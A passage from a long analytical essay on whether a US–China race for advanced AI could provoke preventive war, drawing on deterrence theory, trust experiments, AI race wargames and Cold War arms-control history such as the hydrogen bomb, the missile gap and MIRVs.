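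Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans develop advanced AI first. It could then take what it needed through espionage and try to put AI to better use, so an attack would destroy the work it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control and use a system owned by a private company.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If its security is poor, its rival keeps up and the leader gains little from racing, but if its security is good, the rival may conclude that only force will stop the leader. Strict security would probably also mean moving the work to a few guarded sites, which would make a single attack more effective.

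Theft may not close the gap completely. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states' ability to adapt and run stolen models. By the earlier estimates, the United States has between seven and 16 times China's computing power, so even with a stolen model, China could run far fewer copies than the United States. Whether theft would remove the motive for attack depends on how much of AI's military value comes from the quality of the best model rather than the number of copies a state can run.

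### Nuclear weapons as a limit on what a lead can do

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could shift power far enough to justify either racing or attacking. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A state with superior AI would face the same difficulty with any well-prepared nuclear power, unless it could destroy its rival's weapons in one strike or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

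Fearon thinks a disarming strike and a near-perfect missile defence are both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If a state had a near-perfect missile defence, its rivals would have more reason to look for other ways to deliver weapons, such as smuggling small bombs into its cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because of American work on such defences.

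Applied to the example, Fearon's argument is that war will stay very destructive and that the trailing state's ability to resist won't fall very far. Either would weaken the motive for a preventive attack. His argument also weakens the case for racing, because a lead that can't overcome nuclear deterrence is worth less. Mateusz draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar premise. If no decisive advantage is available, two states that race for one may end up in a stand-off with more dangerous weapons.

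Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a country's nuclear forces as they are now arranged, and that restoring them could be risky as well as expensive. He considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, but thinks each side's fear that the other will strike first could be dangerous in a severe crisis. He also accepts that a large one-sided advantage in hacking could help conventional forces, at least in the short run.

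In 2026 Rendall and colleagues replied that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. They also objected to Fearon's doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, they said, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair warning against relying on present knowledge, but it doesn't answer Fearon's specific points about submarines, decoys and operations that nobody can test. His account seems the better guide to the next few years, when any AI system would have to work through existing sensors, missiles and factories. Neither side has evidence that could settle the question for superintelligence.

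### Whether openness would help

Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who wrote the volume's opening argument, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could follow each other's test results and training runs. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to their decisions.

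Brundage disagrees. He thinks speed itself causes crises, because companies and governments cut corners and have less time to agree on rules. He and Kreps also differ on how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

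Kreps's proposal addresses private information, the first of the two causes of war that Fearon identified in 1995. Openness could prevent an attack by a state that overestimated its rival's progress. It would not solve the commitment problem, because both states in the example knew the odds exactly and still fought. If the leader really is about to gain a decisive advantage, the trailing state might even learn from this openness how long it has left to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more dangerous.

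### When the rival would have accepted restraint

A state whose rival won't accept restraint may need a lead for its own security, and may reasonably accept some risk of a preventive attack to have one. If the rival would have accepted restraint, an agreement could have provided that security, so the state takes on the risk for a lead it didn't need. In the example, the leader could have kept as much as 2.8 under restraint but gets 2.2 from the war.

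Taking the lead in AI can provoke an attack even from a rival that would have been content with restraint. The trailing state in the example is such a rival, and it attacks if the leader pulls ahead because it fears what the leader will be able to do later. The leader would probably take the attack as proof that its rival had been hostile all along, which is the mistake Jervis described in his spiral model.

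Promises to share the benefits of AI after winning don't solve this problem. Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage and then offer AI's benefits to countries that support it. Beijing would have to trust the coalition to share those benefits after it no longer needed Beijing's consent. A verified limit on AI development is easier to rely on because it prevents the shift in power.

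Such a limit would help only while it held. If either side could abandon it and gain a decisive lead within weeks, the other would again have a reason to strike first. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough, since satellites and other outside methods could detect the huge data centres that superintelligence would probably need. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have much more to watch, and a state might get less warning that its rival had broken the agreement.

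Restraint would not remove every threat to AI facilities. As Mueller points out, either country might strike the other's data centres in a war over Taiwan that had begun for other reasons. Competition among American companies could also produce a frightening lead without any government decision to race, so an agreement would have to bind the companies as well. Restraint would avoid the added risk of sabotage or war that comes from racing for a decisive lead, though neither Mueller nor Fearon estimates how large that risk is. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, most of it comes from covert sabotage and the escalation that might follow.

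## Experiments and race games on mistaken mistrust

In most of the formal models, states draw correct conclusions from each other's behaviour. Experimenters can test how well people do this by giving them partners whose moves are ambiguous and paying them according to the result. Because experimenters know what both players intended, they can also measure what a player loses by treating a cooperator as an enemy, which is hard to do from history.

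### When a cooperative move looks like a betrayal

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people at Harvard played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against anonymous partners. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, or do nothing. Each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

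How a player should interpret a hostile move depends on the moves before it. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be someone who always tries to cooperate or someone who always tries to defect, and either type makes the opposite move by accident 12.5% of the time. If the partner's first move is a defection, the chance that the partner is a cooperator falls to 12.5%. If the defection follows one cooperative move, the chance is 50%, and if it follows two, 87.5%. Two governments with no record of keeping agreements on AI are close to the first case, where a single accident does the most damage.

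When accidental defections were possible and the benefit of cooperation was 4 points or more, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two-thirds of the time. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed it was an accident. In sessions with a benefit of 8 and no accidents, players kept cooperating only 42% of the time. Overall cooperation was about as high with one accident in 16 moves (82%) as with none (78%), but it fell to 59% with one in eight.

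Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how many points each would earn against that mix of partners:

| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
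| Stop cooperating for good after one defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

With a benefit of 8, a player who gave up for good after one defection earned 19% less than one who waited for two in a row, and a player who always defected earned 29% less. Even players who always cooperated earned much more than those who always defected, although almost a quarter of the partners always defected. With a benefit of 3, the ranking of these strategies was nearly reversed. This is the only version in which no cooperative strategy can be stable, and people cooperated least in it, in 32% of moves. These results agree with the formal models, in which mistrust causes large losses only when the two sides have a lot to gain from restraint.

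A willing rival that matches what it sees is playing the second strategy in the table. When two such players meet and one defects by accident, the other copies it, and they can keep punishing each other in turn until another accident breaks the pattern. Copying still did well in the experiment because many partners were more patient, but two governments that copied each other would each lack a more patient partner.

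A clever opponent can take advantage of a patient player. With a benefit of 4, a player who defected once at the start and then played a very patient strategy would have earned about 5% more than anyone using the strategies people actually chose, but hardly anyone tried this.

With a benefit of 8, 16% of players in the experiment defected in more than 85% of rounds, though this cost them money. Meeting a partner who opened with cooperation did not make these players more likely to cooperate in the next match. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that they may have expected everyone else to defect, and that they cooperated too rarely to learn they were wrong. A government that always races would likewise not learn whether its rival would have accepted restraint.

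Camerer and colleagues replicated the main result in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The entry lists no other attempts.

### Building trust from a low start

Yoder and Haynes had laboratory subjects play the two-round game from Kydd's theory, in which a first step of the right size should let states willing to cooperate recognise each other. A medium-sized step worked best, as Kydd predicted. But pairs of willing players cooperated much less often than the theory implies, and even the most convincing first steps left the other player quite uncertain.

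Players who were willing to cooperate also found it considerably harder to do so when they began with little trust, so prior trust mattered more than Kydd's model allows. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but may still describe how people behave.

Mistrust can make an offer of restraint fail even when the rival is willing, which affects the calculation of avoidable cost. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing, but a willing rival would trust the offer only 60% of the time. The offer then has a 30% chance of success. By the earlier calculation, it is worth making only if the avoidable cost of racing is at least 2.3 times the loss from a failed offer. If a willing rival were certain to trust the offer, the avoidable cost would only have to be larger than that loss. Some of the cost of racing a willing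 rival may therefore be unavoidable in practice, at least with a single offer.

### Repairing trust after a breach

A government that discovers its mistake may want to stop racing and make an agreement, but by then it has given its rival reasons for distrust. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied how far trust recovers after such a start in *Promises and lies*. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, received $6 in each round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The partner was really a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

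Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received false notes promising to return $12. Before the third round, some got a promise of better behaviour, some an apology, some both, and the rest neither.

Participants who had lost money but had not been lied to trusted their partner again once they saw good behavior. Lies did lasting damage. Among people who received no later message, the estimated long-run chance of passing the money was 37 percentage points lower after deception. The two players together would then earn about $12.28 a round in the long run, compared with $16.72 without deception.

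When the partner had never lied, a promise worked quickly, raising the chance of passing money in the third round by 58 percentage points. After a lie, it raised the chance by only about 7 points. In the long run, promises made no difference in either case, because the partner's behaviour was better evidence than its words. The apology had no clear effect, though Schweitzer and colleagues point out that it included no explanation or offer to make up the loss.

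If governments react similarly, a state that raced openly might still rebuild trust by visibly slowing down. This would be much harder for a state that announced a pause but secretly kept training, even if it cheated only because it wrongly expected the other side to cheat.

The experiment also made trust unusually easy to recover, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept the money. A government that declines to cooperate doesn't usually find out how its rival would have responded, so it may miss the good behaviour that would have restored its trust.

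### Does seeing the other side's view help?

If racing comes from misreading the rival, imagining the situation from its position might help, but it can also make people favor escalation. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested the effect of perspective taking with linked survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of the security dilemma in both countries, with stronger signs among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, often toward escalation, and the effect depended on what they already believed. Someone who thinks the rival is planning an attack will probably imagine that plan more vividly after taking the rival's perspective.

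Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a monograph on competition with China. American observers tend to reason from their own point of view, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial, so trying to take the other side's perspective can worsen the conflict. Abbe still thinks such attempts are necessary, but wants officials to have broader training in how China makes decisions.

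Other experiments have been more encouraging. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, 6,292 respondents considered international agreements with China or India on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Prompting them to think about the other country's position modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among those with weak party ties. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a 2025 preprint that reanalyses earlier data from China and the United States, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, which conflicts with the result of Kertzer and colleagues.

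The findings may differ because people had different subjects in mind. Countries can share the problems of climate change and proliferation, so thinking about a partner's position may reveal a common interest. A military dispute may instead remind people of a threat. AI could have either effect, depending on whether leaders discuss accidents that would hurt everyone or an advantage that one country would use against the other.

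Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found in *Shooting from the Hip* that intuition tends to lead people to stand firm, as in Jervis's deterrence model, while careful thought tends to lead them towards diplomacy. They drew on an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. A race that gives leaders less time to decide could therefore make them more likely to treat a willing rival as an aggressor.

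Even a government that understands its rival correctly has to explain restraint to its own public. An experiment during the US–China trade war, described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, tested ways to present a retreat as a win. Some of them reduced the political damage to the Chinese government from de-escalating. But the United States could undo this effect by claiming a win in the same terms, even if it was the side backing down. An American president who announced an AI agreement as a victory might therefore make it harder for Beijing to keep.

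### The Intelligence Rising games

Race games are less controlled than laboratory experiments but resemble the real situation much more closely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which want to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play.

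A race usually began between the companies. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. As the games went on, the companies tended to side with their own governments, forming an American bloc and a Chinese one. Both blocs spied heavily, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. When one bloc seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Players sometimes fought over Taiwan earlier in a game, but this did not usually settle the outcome.

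The players' neglect of safety fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and the attacks by the losing bloc fit the theory of preventive war. But the games often ended with several teams reaching transformative AI at the same time, which the model doesn't allow.

Cooperation was difficult, and governments usually had to impose it on companies. Teams playing China could do this by nationalising the companies, while American teams relied more on partnerships with private firms. Some teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Yet almost all good outcomes needed coordination between rivals.

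Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war as they ran more games. They also came to think that a successful agreement must guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would have to overcome the commitment problem.

The summary of the games describes cooperation in words such as "hard" and "usually", so it gives no rate to compare with the Harvard experiment. It is also hard to tell how many of the races were mistakes, because teams willing to accept restraint would still have raced if they distrusted the others.

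The frequency of races in the games is weak evidence of how likely a real race is. The designers built Intelligence Rising around the conditions of a race, partly to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Portraying the Chinese leadership is presumably harder. In the games, China generally tried to reduce risk more consistently than the United States, but this is evidence of how players imagined China rather than of what Beijing would do.

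### From players to governments

The Harvard players earned an average of about $22, and a cooperative move cost them less than seven cents. Officials have far more at stake, but it is less clear that they think differently. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and to the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

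Invented scenarios may also be less of a problem than they seem. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that using hypothetical situations substantially changed people's answers. But adding context weakened the effects the researchers were testing. An official with a thick intelligence file might therefore react less strongly to a single new fact than a survey respondent who has read two paragraphs.

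Most of the experiments on trust tested individuals, but governments decide in groups. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reported three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, including valuing a proposal less because an opponent made it. Both results suggest that a cabinet would be at least as slow as the individuals tested to recognise a rival willing to accept restraint.

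The rules of the games may be a bigger obstacle to applying the results to AI than the choice of players. People in the Harvard experiment knew exactly what cooperation was worth and how often accidents happened, while no government knows either about AI. The players also expected more rounds, and patient strategies worked because both sides had time to return to cooperation after a mistake. The US–China competition is similar as long as each new model gives only a temporary advantage. Patience, like Kydd's small first step, would be of little use if one side could win outright by cheating once.

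## Judging a rival's willingness from Cold War archives

Historians have to infer a government's intentions from the records it kept and later released, and most Soviet records stayed secret until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. For four decades, American officials had justified new weapons partly by saying that Moscow would never keep an agreement. The archives let historians check that claim in a few cases.

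### What counts as evidence

In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), the political scientist Deborah Larson counts an opportunity as missed if at least one possible agreement would have suited both states better than no agreement. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union missed several such opportunities, largely because each doubted the other's good faith.

To apply the test, a historian must find out what each side preferred. Leaders have less reason to pose in private than in public, so minutes, letters and diaries are usually better evidence than speeches. But private remarks can also mislead. In May 1952 Paul Nitze, a senior State Department planner, told colleagues that a Soviet diplomat had assured allied delegations that the American arms build-up could not last. Nitze warned that Moscow might have its own reasons for telling the allies this, according to the State Department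 Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952).

Military programmes are hard to fake because they cost money. But a willing rival may arm too, so a large build-up doesn't prove that the rival would have refused a limit. A small build-up may only mean that the state was poor or that its engineers had failed.

The best evidence of a rival's willingness to accept restraint is its reply to a serious offer. In October 1954 the British diplomat Harold Caccia suggested to the State Department that a proposal to suspend nuclear tests would carry no risk of Soviet acceptance and would make good propaganda. If Moscow had refused an offer designed to be refused, historians would have learned little about whether it was willing to suspend testing.

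A rival's willingness to accept restraint is hardest to judge when nobody proposed it. Archives may show what Stalin thought of the hydrogen bomb in 1952, but not how he would have answered a proposal he never received, since the proposal itself might have changed his view of American intentions. Historians can usually establish only what a rival wanted while it was racing a state it considered hostile.

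### The hydrogen bomb test that might have waited

President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a second fuel, and its power has no natural limit. Truman's meeting with his advisers took seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, they nodded, and he said the United States had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, described the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

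Bundy thinks Truman was right, given that his advisers had offered him only two options, to go ahead or to hold back alone. But in October 1949 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two physicists on a government advisory committee, had suggested that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure that such a bomb worked without testing it, and American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. A ban on tests could therefore have stopped the weapon without inspectors. Galison and Bernstein (1989) describe a much wider debate among scientists about whether anyone could build the bomb, how it would affect the existing atomic arsenal, and whether making it was moral.

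Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military science in the Second World War, revived the idea in 1952 as a member of a State Department disarmament panel led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. On 6 May Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, and so learn whether Moscow kept its word. He called this an illustration, not a firm proposal. Allen Dulles of the CIA suggested that each country open one factory or military installation to a neutral United Nations commission, or that the two sides invite each other to watch an atomic test. All three resemble the informative first step that Kydd later modelled.

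John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that a ban without inspection would undermine the American position that inspection had to come first. According to the minutes, Nitze also said the department worried that the Soviets might take a concrete step to reduce tensions, because Western countries might then neglect their defences. A government with that worry has little reason to look for signs that its rival would accept restraint.

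By autumn the panel was arguing for postponing the first American test, planned for 1 November, so that the two governments could try to agree on a ban. Its members thought the test would be a point of no return and that the next president should make the decision. Bush took the case to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. In October the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, told senior officials to put the idea out of their minds and destroy any papers about it.

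Bundy, the panel's secretary, writes that Acheson thought the test had too much momentum to stop, and that nobody asked Truman to delay it for the sake of a ban. The officials who rejected the proposal generally assumed that the Soviets would act in bad faith and did not study how Stalin would reply, but their main reasons concerned American policy and politics.

The test went ahead with a yield of ten megatons. David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955.

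### Would Stalin have agreed?

The historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989) that the United States missed an opportunity by not proposing a test ban, even though nobody could know whether Stalin would have accepted it. The United States was far ahead in ordinary atomic weapons and could have detected a large Soviet test, so it would have risked little by asking.

The weapons physicist Herbert York had already compared the two countries' test programmes and, as Bundy reports, concluded that the Americans could have done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still had time to match it. By the earlier reckoning, York's conclusion makes *B*, the loss from a failed offer, small. If *B* was a tenth of the avoidable cost, the offer was worth making as long as there was more than about a 9% chance that Stalin would accept it and keep to it.

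Bundy accepts York's technical argument but adds that a president who had held back alone and then seen a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage at home. A mutual ban would have been easier to defend, because it would have allowed theoretical research to continue, and the United States could have resumed its programme as soon as it detected a Soviet test.

The Soviet evidence mostly counts against the idea that Stalin would have accepted restraint. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, began work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948. That was 19 months before Truman's decision. In a passage from his memoirs quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, Sakharov wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American decision to give up the weapon,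 even temporarily, as either a trick or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it in both cases.

Holloway came to a similar view in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on newly opened Soviet documents and interviews with scientists. According to a summary in Amok Dispatch, he doubted that Stalin, given his "malevolent and suspicious personality", would have reciprocated American restraint. Holloway's other work describes Stalin's refusal to compromise after Hiroshima, a policy Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

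Yet the Soviet programme was partly a reaction to a mistake about the Americans. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that Soviet leaders took reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort, and so set up the second team, which Sakharov joined. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had no workable design at the time. Each side was racing a rival programme that it thought was more advanced than it really was.

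Sakharov and Holloway were also writing mainly about one-sided American restraint. Bush proposed a mutual ban, which Stalin could have accepted without trusting the Americans to keep it, as long as he preferred that neither side have the hydrogen bomb. He might have preferred this because the Americans were likely to get it first, or he might have rejected a ban because it would have preserved the American lead in atomic bombs. No document shows which view he would have taken. He seems unlikely to have accepted, but the United States would have given up so little by asking that its failure to do so is hard to justify.

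A delay would also have mattered because Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test. A year later his successor as premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. The new leaders continued the hydrogen bomb programme, but from 1955 Moscow repeatedly proposed an end to nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere and lasted without inspectors. A rival's willingness can change within a few years, so a correct judgment of Stalin might not have held for his successors.

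The American test may also have given the Soviets technical help. According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fallout from the test could have revealed the essential secret of the design, that the fuel must be strongly compressed. British scientists learned the same secret from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Yuli Khariton, the chief Soviet weapons designer, later denied that his country had learned anything useful from the American fallout, so it remains uncertain whether racing helped the Soviets in this way.

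Bush's plan depended on an unusual feature of the technology. A state had to test the weapon, and other states could detect the test from far away. AI has no equally clear signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what it is training.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which showed that it could also send a nuclear warhead to another continent. An American intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The actual numbers were far lower:

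| | Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 forecast for 1960 | 100 | – |
| 1958 forecast for 1961–62 | 500 | – |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | – |
| Actual number, 1961 | 4 | 40 |
| Actual number, 1962 | 36 | 203 |

The 1962 totals come from Holloway, who adds that the United States had 144 missiles on submarines and the Soviet Union had 72. The American nuclear stockpile had grown to more than 27,000 weapons, about eight times the Soviet stockpile.

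The 1958 forecast estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, ordered far fewer. His first ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so he deployed only a handful and waited for a better model. In public he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the alarm because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no rapid build-up, but the planes' coverage was incomplete. Satellite photographs confirmed his doubts by the summer of 1961. By then Kennedy had accused Eisenhower of complacency and won the presidency.

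Khrushchev thought an earlier crisis had taught him that bluffing worked. In November 1956 he threatened Britain and France with missile attacks that he could not have carried out, and they soon withdrew from the Suez Canal. Holloway notes that most historians give American financial pressure much more credit for the withdrawal. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he had also refused to let foreign inspectors travel around the Soviet Union because they would have discovered how weak it was. American officials usually took such refusals as a sign that Moscow had something aggressive to hide.

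Khrushchev was cutting his armed forces while he boasted about missiles. By his own figures, they fell from about 5.8 million people in 1955 to 3.6 million in January 1960, when he announced a further cut of 1.2 million. The cuts were real, but they are weak evidence that he would have accepted restraint. A hostile state could also have made them to save money on conventional forces while relying more on nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower was doing. In July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the latest cut and raised military spending by about a third. He blamed American increases, although his own threats over Berlin had helped to cause them.

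### What the false alarm cost

Kennedy began expanding the American missile force in early 1961. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Defence secretary Robert McNamara said that year that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is the closest thing in the case to an official admission that some of the cost was avoidable.

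Most of the new missiles entered service after satellites had disproved the missile gap. Washington kept building partly because it was uncertain about future Soviet production, and partly because the air force and its allies in Congress wanted more missiles than McNamara approved. Better intelligence in 1958 might have made the build-up smaller or slower, though nobody can say by how much.

It is also unclear how much the build-up contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration publicly announced that the United States was well ahead, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. In May 1962 he decided to send missiles to Cuba. The Soviets planned to place 40 launchers there, more than their whole ICBM force, so the deployment offered a quick way to close the gap. Holloway thinks Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, but infers from the mix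 of weapons sent that strengthening the Soviet strategic position was the more important goal.

This supports the view that American missiles helped prompt the decision, but they were not the only source of Soviet weakness. The United States already had many more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union and bases close to Soviet borders. Khrushchev had also started his campaign over Berlin in 1958, when many Americans believed the United States was falling behind. A smaller American build-up would have reduced his motive for the Cuban gamble without removing it.

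Historians also disagree about why the Soviet Union later expanded its missile force. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. In March 1963 Moscow ordered development of the UR-100, a light ICBM that it later deployed in the hundreds. The timing suggests a response to humiliation, but Soviet missile designers had their own reasons to press for large orders. In 1972 an agreement froze the totals at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet ICBMs. Harold Brown, a later American defence secretary, argued that Soviet forces grew whether or not the United States was building. The record partly supports him, since Soviet ICBM numbers kept rising after 1967 while American numbers stayed level. But the Americans were by then putting several warheads on each missile.

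The missile gap was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The opened records showed how few Khrushchev owned, but not whether he would have accepted a limit on them. He might have wanted a limit because he was behind, or he might equally have refused one because a verifiable agreement would have exposed his bluff about the size of his arsenal.

### A rival that signed and cheated

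In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. Moscow then expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the programme when he defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American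 sites in late 1991. The case shows that the Soviet Union would break a ban that nobody could check, but not that it would have refused or broken one with inspections. Inspections might also have corrected the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

### Which signs proved reliable

The archives establish whether the rival was willing to accept restraint in only one of these three cases, biological weapons, and only for an agreement without inspections. They suggest that Stalin would probably have refused a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb, but this is not certain. For the missile gap, they corrected estimates of the number of Soviet missiles, which satellites had largely done by 1961. The cases are too few and too famous to show how often such judgments about a rival are wrong in general.

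In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis, who proposed the spiral model, concluded that the security dilemma explained only part of the conflict. Both governments wanted security, but each also saw the other's social system as a threat and hoped to change more of the world than the other could accept. The Cold War would therefore have continued in some form even if both sides had understood each other's military plans.

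Cold War hostility did not rule out particular agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they still expected to be enemies. A rival's general aims are therefore a poor guide to whether it will accept a specific limit that serves its interests.

The most reliable signs of willingness were actions that an aggressor would have been reluctant to take. In April 1953 Eisenhower said that the Soviet Union could prove its good faith by, among other things, signing a treaty to restore Austria's independence. Moscow signed one in 1955 and withdrew its troops, giving up territory that would have been useful in an attack on Western Europe. Under a treaty signed in 1987, it destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors check. Some American officials had doubted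 that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was sincere, but the inspections gave them good evidence of his willingness years before historians could read his papers.

Soviet boasts exaggerated the country's strength, and other governments could infer almost nothing from its signature on the biological weapons treaty. Its refusal of inspections was ambiguous, because a state may refuse in order to hide either weakness or cheating. China's statements and actions on AI limits call for the same caution. The most useful evidence would be a concession that required real sacrifice, or a reply to a serious offer whose terms could be verified.

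## Multiple-warhead missiles and whether a missed chance for limits can return

The 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile numbers did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both countries were working on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile hit several separate targets. They had failed to ban MIRVs around 1970, when a ban would have been fairly easy to check, and they spent much of the next three decades trying to undo the result.

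With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each one it destroys, so it gains little by striking first. With MIRVs, one missile can destroy several. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight accurate warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the American Minuteman force of about 1,000 missiles. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

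### Two proposals that could not meet

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that President Johnson authorised the American programme for multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in January 1965, partly in response to Soviet missile defences. Two years later, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that a ban on MIRV tests would need inspectors on the ground, although the evidence suggested that satellites could monitor it.

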